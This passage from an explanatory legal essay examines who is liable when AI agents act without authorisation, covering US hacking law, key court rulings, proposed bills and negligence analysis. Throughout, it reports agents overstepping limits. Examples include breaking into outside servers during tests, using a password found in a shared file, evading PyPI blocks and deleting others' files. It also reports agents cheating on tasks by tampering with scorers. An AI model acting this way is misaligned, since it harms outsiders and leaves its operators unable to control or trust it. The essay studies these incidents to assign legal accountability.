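Everything so far assumes a provider that runs the model and can see what it does. But anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and run a copy on their own computer. Kimi K2.5, which powered some of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, is an example. The developer of such a model has no account to suspend and no transcripts to search when someone runs a private copy. It can release a better version, but it can't recall the old one or make anyone install the new one. The owner of a copy can also retrain it to remove its safeguards against doing harm. Even if a shutdown order bound the developer, every private copy could keep running.

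Many people run open-weight models on rented computing power, which narrows the gap. The hosting company can close an account much as Anthropic can, though it may know little about what the model is doing. The model's licence may also forbid certain uses, but to enforce it the developer first has to find out who broke it.

Tracing an agent is difficult even when a large company runs it. A website receives a network address and a label naming the visitor's software. The address may belong to a cloud service with thousands of customers, and the visitor can set the label to anything. Transluce had this problem with the agents on government websites. If an agency can name the right provider and the exact time of a visit, the provider can search its records and find the account. If the agency doesn't know which provider to ask, it would have to ask all of them, and an agent on a private machine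 would not be in any provider's records.

One remedy is for agents to identify themselves. The company that runs an agent publishes a cryptographic key, and the agent signs each request with a matching secret key, so the website can check that the request comes from that company. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025. Signatures let a site admit some agents, refuse others and send complaints to the company responsible. They don't help against an agent that uses an ordinary browser and doesn't sign its requests, because it looks like a person and the site can't refuse every unsigned request.

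Platforms can also make misuse harder without knowing who is behind it. They can limit requests, require an account or a phone number, or suspend accounts for misuse. Such obstacles considerably delayed Mythos 5, which could publish its package only after it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Stricter checks would have kept out more agents, but also some of the volunteers who publish free software on PyPI.

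The directory in the invented case could have shown full profiles only to members, but that would have made it less useful to everyone else. The partner could have protected its database with less inconvenience by requiring a code from an employee's phone as well as a password. The password in the shared file would then have been useless to the agent. A firm shouldn't have to defend itself against its own partner's software, but requiring a code costs far less than 40,000 dollars.

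## Access without permission and the need for intent

The partner firm in the invented case has no contract to sue on, and suspending an account won't pay back its 40,000 dollars. The firm might turn next to the law against hacking. In the United States this is mainly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal statute from the 1980s. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and victims can sue.

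Under this Act, whether a person had permission for the access is a separate question from whether they intended it, though the two are easy to confuse. If a hotel key card opens every door by mistake and a tired guest walks into the wrong room, the guest has no permission to enter, but few people would call it burglary. When human hackers gain access without permission, they nearly always intend to, because hardly anyone gets past a password by accident. An AI agent's access, however, can be plainly unauthorised although no person intended it. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law "assumes a human intended the break-in".

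### When access is unauthorised

The leading case is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He used his own valid login, though his department allowed searches only for police work. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the Act. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a person exceeds authorised access by taking information from an off-limits part of a computer, such as a restricted folder, but not by using permitted access for an improper purpose. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down for each person. It did not decide whether a contract or written policy can count as a gate, or only a technical barrier.

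The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, dealt with public websites in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ, a data company, used software to copy public LinkedIn profiles and continued after LinkedIn told it to stop. Anyone could view the profiles without logging in, so the court concluded, at an early stage of the case, that hiQ probably needed no permission and so did not access them "without authorization".

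LinkedIn still won. The trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by copying data and using fake profiles, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction. A site owner who makes data public therefore gets little help from hacking law, but may have a good claim for breach of contract if they can prove that a contract existed.

Someone can have a working password without having permission to use it. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), former employees of a recruitment firm entered its database with the login of a current employee who had agreed to share it. The Ninth Circuit held that the access was unauthorised because the firm had withdrawn the former employees' permission and a colleague could not restore it.

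Some of what Anthropic's models did on real websites falls between reading public data and bypassing a password. In the Georgia case, the model avoided a fee by using a token that the state's old website issued to visitors. The state could argue that the fee was the gate. Anthropic could answer that the gate was up because it opened for every visitor, whatever the operator intended. I expect courts to disagree about such cases for some time.

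### Who accesses a site when an agent does the browsing

The most important ruling on agents so far concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon for the user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Only the user's computer exchanges data with Amazon.

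Amazon told Perplexity both before and after the launch that it did not allow this. Labeling the Assistant's visits as an agent's would have let Amazon block them, and Perplexity chose not to do so. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon's site while the case continued.

The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August 2026. Writing for the court, Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned roughly as follows:

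1. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and that word covers people and companies.
2. The Assistant, however advanced, is a tool, so it can't be the one who accesses anything.
3. Access means entering a computer system, and Perplexity's servers never entered Amazon's. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not enough.
4. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

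Because the Act is mainly a criminal statute, the court also resolved doubts in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity get in.

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures had sent messages through the accounts of consenting Facebook users and carried on after Facebook told it to stop, and the Ninth Circuit held it liable. Smith answered that the earlier court had only assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. This is a fair reading, but the two cases are still similar. According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the June hearing that one could say "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy.

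McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision as better than the precedent it replaced. Eric Goldman, who runs the blog where the post appeared, was less sure of its consequences. A provider that does more for its users may at some point count as the one accessing the site, but nobody knows where that point is. If Perplexity is not liable, Amazon might pursue its own customers instead. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users.

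### Why the ruling does not settle unasked acts

A shopper who asks an agent for running shoes on Amazon wants it to go to Amazon, so it is natural to treat the visit as the shopper's. But nobody at the sales firm wanted its agent to open the partner's database. Perplexity argued in court that the Assistant has no intent apart from what its user directs. If this is true of agents in general, there is no intent behind an act that no user directed.

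The technical set-up may also differ, since many agents run on a company's servers and connect to other computers directly. Ropes & Gray expect that this design could lead to a different result. Smith expressly left open whether a provider might control an agent closely enough to be the one who enters. Even if a court decided that the provider had accessed the partner's database, it would still have to find that the provider intended to, and the provider had probably never heard of the partner.

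The break-in at Hugging Face is simpler in one way, because OpenAI was running its own models for its own test and a court could not attribute the access to a customer. If anyone accessed Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI did. Intent is still in dispute. Judge John Hinderaker, who also sat on the Amazon case, asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Even if one does, its intent would have to count as some person's, because the Act applies only to persons.

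The decision is narrow in other ways. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the court did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation, or whether a developer could be responsible for its agent under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract.

### What a claim under the Act requires

To win under the provision that Amazon used, a company has to show that:

1. the defendant intentionally accessed a computer
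2. the defendant had no authorisation or went beyond it
3. the defendant obtained information by doing so
4. the information came from a "protected computer", which includes practically any computer connected to the internet
5. the violation caused losses of at least 5,000 dollars within a year

The last requirement applies to civil suits, and a prosecutor can charge the basic offence without it. The Act defines loss to include the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring data. In the Amazon case, the trial judge counted the hours employees spent building tools to block Comet, and the appeals court did not rule on the point. Some courts have been stricter since *Van Buren*, in which the Supreme Court linked loss to technological harm such as corrupted files. The cost of finding out what an intruder saw is therefore a better basis for a claim than the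 cost of reassuring customers.

A victim must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage, which matters when a provider finds violations months later. The Act also bars claims for negligent software design, so someone who argues that a provider trained a model carelessly must sue under a different law.

Intent is the hardest element to prove. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes a Justice Department policy under which prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not consider bringing a charge for these hacks under the current statute.

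Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) sorts cases by how much a person directed the agent. If a user tells an agent to hack, the agent is an instrument and the user is guilty under ordinary rules. If neither the developer nor the operator could have anticipated the intrusion, criminal intent is very hard to prove. Between these are cases where a user gives vague instructions to an agent with known hacking skills. Alston & Bird think a court might then ask whether the intrusion was foreseeable enough. That test seems too generous to prosecutors, because a person can foresee that something may happen without knowing or intending that it will, as a parent does when lending the car to a teenager who may speed.

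Prosecutors would do better to argue wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court allowed it to stand in for knowledge when a defendant believes that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it, but said that recklessness is not enough. OpenAI's staff let their test continue after the security alert in June. This could be wilful blindness if somebody suspected a break-in and chose not to look, but not if they simply misread the alert, even if that was a bad mistake.

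### Is it reckless to switch off safeguards?

Several law firms have looked for a way around the problem of intent. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, point to section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the Act, which mentions recklessness. They argue that a company may recklessly disregard a known risk if it gives a powerful model the task of exploiting software flaws, disables its safeguards and leaves it some connection to the internet.

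The provision applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". "Reckless" may be a fair description of what happened, but in the statute it applies only to the damage, and the access must be intentional. A similar law for houses would cover a burglar who breaks in and leaves a candle burning that starts a fire. It would not cover someone who leaves a candle burning at home and burns down the house next door, because that person was reckless but did not break in.

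The next provision, section 1030(a)(5)(C), covers intentional unauthorised access that causes damage and loss, without requiring recklessness. A victim who can show that a company intended the access therefore doesn't need to prove recklessness, and proving recklessness can't make up for a lack of intent. Damage means only the impairment of data or a system, so it would include the deletion of the user account by Opus 4.7 but probably not the reading or copying of a file.

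Cohen and colleagues rely on two cases. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student who had released a self-copying program onto the early internet. Morris wanted the program to spread quietly, but he misjudged how fast it would copy itself, and computers at universities and military sites crashed. The court held that the law required intent to access the computers, but not intent to damage them. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a car owner complained that a remote software update had damaged his car's electronics. The court found that he had adequately alleged intent, which is much easier than proving it.

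Morris sent out a program meant to enter other people's computers, and Porsche sent out an update meant for its customers' cars. In both cases, only the harm was unintended. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted its agents to stay inside a test environment.

The theory's defenders have a good answer to this. Morris didn't choose his victims either. He released a program that could break into computers and left it to find its own targets. A company that tells agents to break into computers, removes the filters that would stop them and runs them near the internet has arguably done much the same, and shouldn't be excused because it hoped they would attack only the right computers. This argument is weakest where the company built a real barrier, which is evidence that it wanted the agents to stay inside. It is stronger for AISI's test, in which the agents had internet access and no instruction to leave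 outsiders alone.

The answer also gets stronger as incidents accumulate. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that by autumn OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed several, and Meta had disclosed that one of its models hacked another company during a test. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Johnson that only the first company could say it didn't know its agents might do this. He thinks a repetition after a second, third or fourth incident is at least "knowing".

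Criminal law often treats a result as known when it is practically certain. According to AISI's figures, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action against outsiders in 9 of 43 runs. A person who starts one more run under the same conditions therefore faces a risk of about one in five, which is far from practical certainty. But if the runs are independent, a person who repeats all 43 has only about one chance in 24,000 of avoiding every such incident, so at least one is practically certain. The risk of unauthorised access is lower, because not every incident was a break-in.

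Still, a large carmaker is practically certain that some of its cars will kill people, and courts don't treat those deaths as intentional. Knowing how often an agent enters computers without permission is different from knowing that it is about to enter a particular one. Courts would probably call going ahead with only the first kind of knowledge recklessness, which isn't enough for access under this statute. The theory might succeed against a laboratory that repeats a known failure without adding a barrier or changing its instructions, but it has little chance against a firm of 12 people whose agent found a password.

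Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessment before they reduce any safeguards. This is sensible, but it can backfire, because an accurate record of the risk also proves that the company knew about it, and such knowledge is one of the two elements of recklessness.

### Rules with other mental requirements

Other laws on computers and email require different things of a person's mind, and some are easier to apply to an unasked act.

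| Rule | What the person must have intended or known | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA, obtaining information | Intended the access and knew the facts that made it unauthorised | Prosecutors, and victims with losses of 5,000 dollars |
| Trespass to chattels | Intended the contact with the computer | The owner, if the contact harmed the computer |
| CAN-SPAM Act, several basic rules | Nothing, if the regulator only wants an order to stop | Regulators, states and internet providers |
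| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Intended the access and knew it was unauthorised | Prosecutors |

**Trespass to chattels** is the civil wrong of interfering with someone's movable property. The owner has to show that the defendant meant to make contact with the property, but not that the defendant knew this was wrong. So a guest who mistakenly leaves a restaurant with someone else's coat may be liable to its owner, even though the mistake isn't theft.

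The difficulty for the owner is proving harm. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent six rounds of critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel staff. California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor slowed them down. The court did not count the time staff lost reading the emails or the effort Intel spent trying to block them. An agent that overloads a small website could cause harm that counts, but one that quietly reads a database probably doesn't. The owner would also have to show that a person intended the contact, which is easier if the user sent the agent to the site than if the agent found it by itself.

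The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 is the main federal law on commercial email. It allows unsolicited advertising but requires accurate headers and subject lines, a postal address and a working way to opt out. An agent that nobody told about these rules could easily leave out the address.

The Act applies to anyone who "initiates" a commercial email, either by sending it or by "procuring" it. Procuring means intentionally paying or inducing another person to send the message on one's behalf. That definition fits the use of an AI agent poorly, because the agent is not another person. But the definition of sending does not require intent. If software that the firm set running sends a message advertising the firm from the firm's own mail account, a court would probably find that the firm sent it. Treating the agent as a tool makes the firm responsible here, whereas it protected Perplexity in the Amazon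 case.

The Federal Trade Commission can get an order to stop some kinds of violation without proving the sender's state of mind. To get fines, it generally has to show that the sender knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that the conduct was unlawful. Recipients can't sue under the Act.

British law is stricter about the emails. Businesses generally need consent before they send marketing emails to individuals, with an exception for existing customers, and the rule covers anyone who sends such emails or "instigates" them. EU countries have similar rules. The British rule mostly doesn't cover company addresses, so much depends on whether the 4,000 strangers were using work or personal addresses.

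**The UK's Computer Misuse Act** of 1990 makes it easier to settle who accessed a computer, but not whether they had the required intent. A person commits the basic offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. Starting an agent causes a computer to perform a function. The intent doesn't have to concern any particular computer, so if someone tells an agent to break in wherever it can, it is no defence that the agent chose the target. But a person who never intended unauthorised access does not commit the offence, however careless they were.

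A separate offence in the same Act covers recklessly impairing a computer. Again, recklessness applies only to the harm, and the person must know that the act is unauthorised. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems likewise requires member states to punish intentional access. The difficulty over acts that nobody asked an agent to perform therefore arises outside American law too.

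### Attempts to close the gap

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". According to Cohen and colleagues, this includes "employing AI agents" to take data unlawfully for a criminal or unlawful purpose. Like the providers' usage policies, the order describes a person using an agent as a tool. An executive order can set prosecutors' priorities, but it can't remove the intent requirement from the offence.

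On 29 September a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under California's computer-access law. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group wants an injunction against unauthorised access and no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". California's law covers a person who knowingly "causes" a computer "to be accessed", which fits a company running agents better than the federal wording does, but the requirement to act "knowingly" is still an obstacle. The law also gives the right to sue to owners and lessees of the affected computers or data, so the group may first have to show that it can sue. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue.

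The next day a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists five witnesses, including Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown. Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the reports on the Hugging Face incident. He said the result would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

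The comparison conveys how serious the conduct was, but it adds a person who decided to break in, and there was no such person in the real case. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm also warned that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit the use of hacking laws. He recommended state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair practices as other ways to hold companies to account.

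LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also proposed that Congress change the CFAA so that people could sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack. The Act already lets victims sue, so the change would achieve little unless it also relaxed the intent requirement. For serious injury or death, Ohm proposed liability without proof of fault.

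The subcommittee's chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, has a bill of his own with the Democrat Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the CFAA and apply different tests to operators and developers. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a news report in Chinese, describes them as follows:

- An operator is liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
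- A developer is liable if it fails to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knows or should know that its agent is able to hack.

Both would face civil and criminal liability, and state attorneys general and the federal government could both prosecute. The test for developers would change the law much more. Every leading provider knows that its models can hack, because it tests them for hacking ability and publishes the results. The only real dispute would be whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is close to the ordinary question in a negligence case. Serious crimes rarely depend on that question, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

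The test for the operator's liability is less clear. According to Roll Call, Hawley described it as liability for "reckless deployment", which suggests that an operator could be liable for ignoring a serious risk. In 葉's account, the operator must know what the agent will do, and "recklessly" describes the agent. Many cases would depend on which reading is right. For example, a business that had read about Mythos 5 and still gave it an impossible task might be reckless without knowing that the agent would hack anyone.

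Reports from the same week also differ on the bill's status. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) described it as introduced on 1 October, while LaCasse wrote a day later that the senators had announced plans to introduce it. Either way, it faces the same January deadline as the AI Kill Switch Act. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 2 December House Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and push for new rules, and Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws. The Republicans may have a point about hacks that somebody ordered, but it is doubtful that the main existing law applies when nobody ordered the hack.

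### The emails, the directory and the database

The 4,000 emails fall mostly under spam law. In the United States they may be lawful if each one was honest, gave a postal address and let the recipient opt out. If any email failed to meet these conditions, the firm is probably responsible as the sender, even though it never chose how many to send or read the text. Regulators rarely pursue a firm of this size over one week's emails. A trespass claim would fail because a single unwanted message doesn't impair the recipient's computer.

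The directory would struggle to protect the 60,000 profiles under the CFAA if anyone could view them without logging in. The rate limit doesn't change much, because LinkedIn also slowed down and blocked suspicious visitors, and the Ninth Circuit still treated its public profiles as open to all. The answer could change if the agent opened an account to reach members-only profiles. The directory's 7,000 dollars in costs would meet the threshold for a civil suit if they qualify as loss, but that wouldn't make the access unauthorised. The directory still has a better claim in contract, if anyone accepted its terms.

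The partner's database required a password, so the first question is how the password got into the shared file. If the partner had given it to the firm so that staff could use the database for some limited purpose, the firm could cite *Van Buren* and argue that access was authorised even for another purpose. If an employee of the partner had shared it without authority, or someone at the firm had copied it, the access was almost certainly unauthorised. The agent obtained information, and 40,000 dollars is eight times the threshold.

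The partner's claim then fails on intent, because nobody at the firm knew that the agent would open the database. The claim also fails under section 1030(a)(5)(B), because the agent only read the data, which isn't damage as the Act defines it, and no person intended the access.

The firm's position would change once somebody there found out about the access. Suppose the sales manager reads the log on Tuesday, sees where the new leads came from and lets the agent carry on. When the agent opens the database again on Wednesday, the manager knows whose it is and that the firm has no permission to use it. A prosecutor could then argue that the firm intended Wednesday's access, though not Monday's. For Monday's access, the partner would need a law that requires only carelessness.

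## Reasonable care by users, deployers and developers

The law of negligence requires only carelessness. A shopkeeper who mops the floor and puts out no sign may have to compensate a customer who slips, even though the shopkeeper wished nobody any harm. In California, people answer for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill", a rule in the state's Civil Code that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes. To win, a claimant has to prove five things:

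1. **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant reasonable care.
2. **Breach.** The defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same position.
3. **Causation.** The harm would not have happened without the breach.
4. **Foreseeable harm.** A reasonable person could have foreseen harm of this kind.
5. **Recoverable loss.** The claimant suffered a loss that the courts compensate in negligence cases.

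In the invented case, the partner would argue that the sales firm owed it some care over its password because the two work together. The firm let an agent read a file containing the password and limited only the agent's spending. The agent could not have opened the database without the password, and a reasonable firm could have foreseen that it would use it. The partner lost 40,000 dollars. Each of these points is open to dispute, and the loss may be the hardest to establish.

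None of the five depends on what the agent meant or knew. The careless act is a person's choice, usually made before the agent started, and the agent's conduct only links that choice to the harm. The partner also does not have to show that the firm itself "accessed" the database, an issue that caused Amazon difficulty against Perplexity.

### Choices that can be careless

Users, deployers and developers all make choices that affect what an agent can do to outsiders. The table gives examples of choices that a court might call careless.

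| Choice | User | Deployer | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access granted | Connects a work mailbox to an agent that needs only a calendar | Leaves another firm's password where the agent can read it | Sells an agent that can read every file unless someone restricts it |
| Limits stated | Sets no maximum number of emails | Gives no rule about other people's systems | Trains the model on too few tasks that it should abandon |
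| Approvals required | Turns approvals off for a task that reaches strangers | Lets bulk actions run without review | Offers no way to require approval for risky actions only |
| Model chosen | Picks a model known to ignore limits | Switches to a cheaper model without testing it | Releases the version that gives up less readily |
| Safeguards removed | Approves an action that a monitor has denied three times | Runs a hacking test without filters or a working barrier | Supplies a model without filters and sets no conditions |
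| Warnings given | Ignores a complaint from a website | Doesn't tell staff what the agent can reach | Mentions a known fault only deep in a technical document |

Many of these precautions are ordinary software engineering. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) note that agents often reach other companies' services through an API, an interface that accepts only certain requests. They argue that an API can restrain an agent more firmly than the law restrains a human representative, who responds to incentives and penalties. The PocketOS deletion supports their argument, since a properly restricted token would have prevented it, but somebody has to set the restriction.

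A claimant has to name a particular precaution that the defendant failed to take. Saying that the defendant used an AI agent is not enough, just as saying that a defendant drove a car is not enough after a collision.

### Risky agents without intentions

Two Yale law professors, Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, want this approach to apply far beyond negligence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

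1. Many laws make liability depend on what the person who acted intended.
2. AI programs do not have intentions in the way that humans do.
3. People could therefore escape liability by having a program do what a person would otherwise have done.
4. To prevent this, courts should apply objective standards, such as reasonable care, to the people who design, deploy and use the programs.

An objective standard measures conduct against what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking. Ayres and Balkin would also let courts presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. In general, they write, replacing a human with an AI system should not lower anyone's duty of care. If it would be careless to give a temporary worker the partner's password and no instructions, it is careless to do the same with an agent.

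Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes considers a person's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making threats had some awareness of how his messages would come across, because people might otherwise avoid lawful speech for fear of making a mistake. Ayres and Balkin argue that this concern doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence.

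Ayres and Balkin would apply a test of reasonableness to the person who uses the program, even where the law now requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, this test might save the partner's claim, but it might also make a sales manager a criminal for writing a poor instruction. Their argument is convincing where the result is compensation, but much less so where it is prison. Negligence law already uses an objective standard, so the partner can rely on it without any reform.

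Reasonable care depends on a party's role. Ayres and Balkin imagine one company that trains a model, another that adapts it and a third that offers it to the public, each with duties that fit its part. Designers should test for risks, build in filters, keep updating the system and warn users, and a warning does not excuse a careless design. Their examples concern defamation and copyright. In the defamation example, a person may still read the text before publishing it. When an agent opens a database, nobody has a chance to check first, so the precautions taken beforehand matter more.

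Whether agents can have intentions for legal purposes is disputed. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites experiments in which autonomous agents persisted with goals and developed strategies. It proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat AI conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose, without making AI systems legal persons. The dispute could matter a great deal under a hacking statute, but it barely affects a negligence claim, which can succeed whether or not the agent had intentions.

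### Can anyone foresee what a changing system will do?

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, doubt that fault can settle who is responsible for what an agent does. They use "fluid agency" to mean behaviour that is partly random, changes as the user and the system interact, and adapts to new settings. They say that courts can usually assign responsibility if the user controls the result, as with a word processor, or if the maker can foresee the uses and harms, as with a program built only to diagnose a disease. An agent weakens both conditions, because the user doesn't choose its steps and the maker doesn't know its tasks.

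Mukherjee and Chang expect courts to err, sometimes by holding nobody liable and sometimes by blaming the nearest human. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a Tesla driver who was using Autopilot in a fatal crash and pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter. A user who faces a claim over security flaws they couldn't have spotted in AI-written code is in a similar position.

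This argument is weak on the question of what a defendant has to foresee. Courts generally require the kind of harm to have been foreseeable, but not the exact sequence of events. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that badly burned him. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable and that this was enough.

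By December 2026, the kinds of harm in the invented case were foreseeable too. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a larger but less reliable collection of 3,607 user reports. An AI classifier labelled 237 of them as unauthorised access, 73 as unauthorised communication and 49 as misuse of credentials. Nobody has verified the reports, and the collectors rated about 79% of them negligible or minor. But unproven reports can still count as a warning, just as a restaurant ought to check its fridge when several customers say the shellfish made them ill, without waiting for a laboratory test.

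The date of the harm and the defendant's expertise both matter. Courts judge a laboratory by what a competent laboratory would know. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model, tested before its release, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The test ran without the filters that normally block such attacks, but OpenAI would still find it hard to call a similar attack on an outsider unimaginable. A firm of 12 people doesn't have to read testing reports, but it might be expected to notice general news such as Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Scientific American, August 2026).

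A claimant can stretch this reasoning too far by describing the kind of harm too broadly. If it is "something goes wrong with software", every software failure is foreseeable and the foreseeability requirement excludes nothing. A description such as "the agent uses a login that nobody gave it and enters another company's system" is narrow enough for people to know what to guard against, and it covers what happened to the partner.

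Mukherjee and Chang allow that a general class of harm can be foreseeable, and their worry about blaming the nearest human still holds despite the objection. If the agent was certain to disregard a clear instruction, a careful user could have done little. Their claim that human and machine contributions are impossible to separate is weaker. Anthropic separated them to some extent by rerunning its own incidents, which isn't possible with a human employee, who can only say what they would have done.

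### How much care is enough

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known answer in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge with no attendant aboard broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. He compared three quantities: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Suppose the sales firm could require a person to approve all bulk actions, such as mass emails and large downloads. The approvals would cost $2,000 a year in staff time and remove a 3% yearly risk of the $47,000 loss. The expected loss is 0.03 × $47,000 = $1,410 a year. Since the approvals cost more than that, the firm is not negligent for going without them. It would be negligent only if the risk exceeded about 4.3% a year.

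Suppose the provider has 10,000 customers like this firm and could remove the same risk for one year by spending a million dollars on the model. The fix would prevent 14.1 million dollars of expected loss (10,000 × 1,410 dollars), so leaving it out is negligent. It costs 100 dollars per customer, a twentieth of what each customer would pay for approvals. Even if the million dollars removed only a tenth of the risk, the fix would be worth making.

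The formula applies to each precaution separately, so the firm could still be careless for leaving out a one-sentence instruction, even if it wasn't careless for leaving out approvals. Telling the agent to stay out of other companies' systems might take 20 dollars of someone's time, and would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly risk from 3% to 2.95%.

In practice nobody knows these numbers exactly. The 3% is invented, and a real provider could only estimate it from its records. The burden of a fix also includes more than engineering. A lawyer defending Anthropic's choice to release the more usable version of Mythos 5 would count the loss of usability in the other version as part of the burden.

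The formula's result also depends on which losses count toward L. The 47,000 dollar figure leaves out the time of 4,000 strangers and the privacy of the people behind 60,000 copied profiles. If a court valued each copied profile at 33 cents, the total loss would rise to 66,800 dollars and the expected loss to 2,004, and the firm would have to pay for approvals. There is no market price for having your details copied, or for a detective's time on a false lead in a murder case.

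This reasoning also leaves out fairness. If the firm reasonably skips the approvals and the harm happens anyway, the firm has saved 2,000 dollars a year while the partner pays 40,000. The partner gained nothing from the agent and had no say in the decision. Some people see this as a reason to hold the firm liable even when it was not at fault.

Judges rarely do this arithmetic, and juries usually hear only about a reasonable person. Common practice in an industry is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't prove it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they would have avoided with working radios. Few tugs had radios then, but Hand still held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, the defence that OpenAI's hacking test was "totally normal" doesn't prove that the company took reasonable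 care.

### Whether the choice of model can be careless

Until recently, businesses had little independent evidence of how often different models break rules. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes the results of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, or cheating, on ordinary tasks. The tracker reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

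| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The Claude and Grok figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report in Ukrainian. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating in a way that includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

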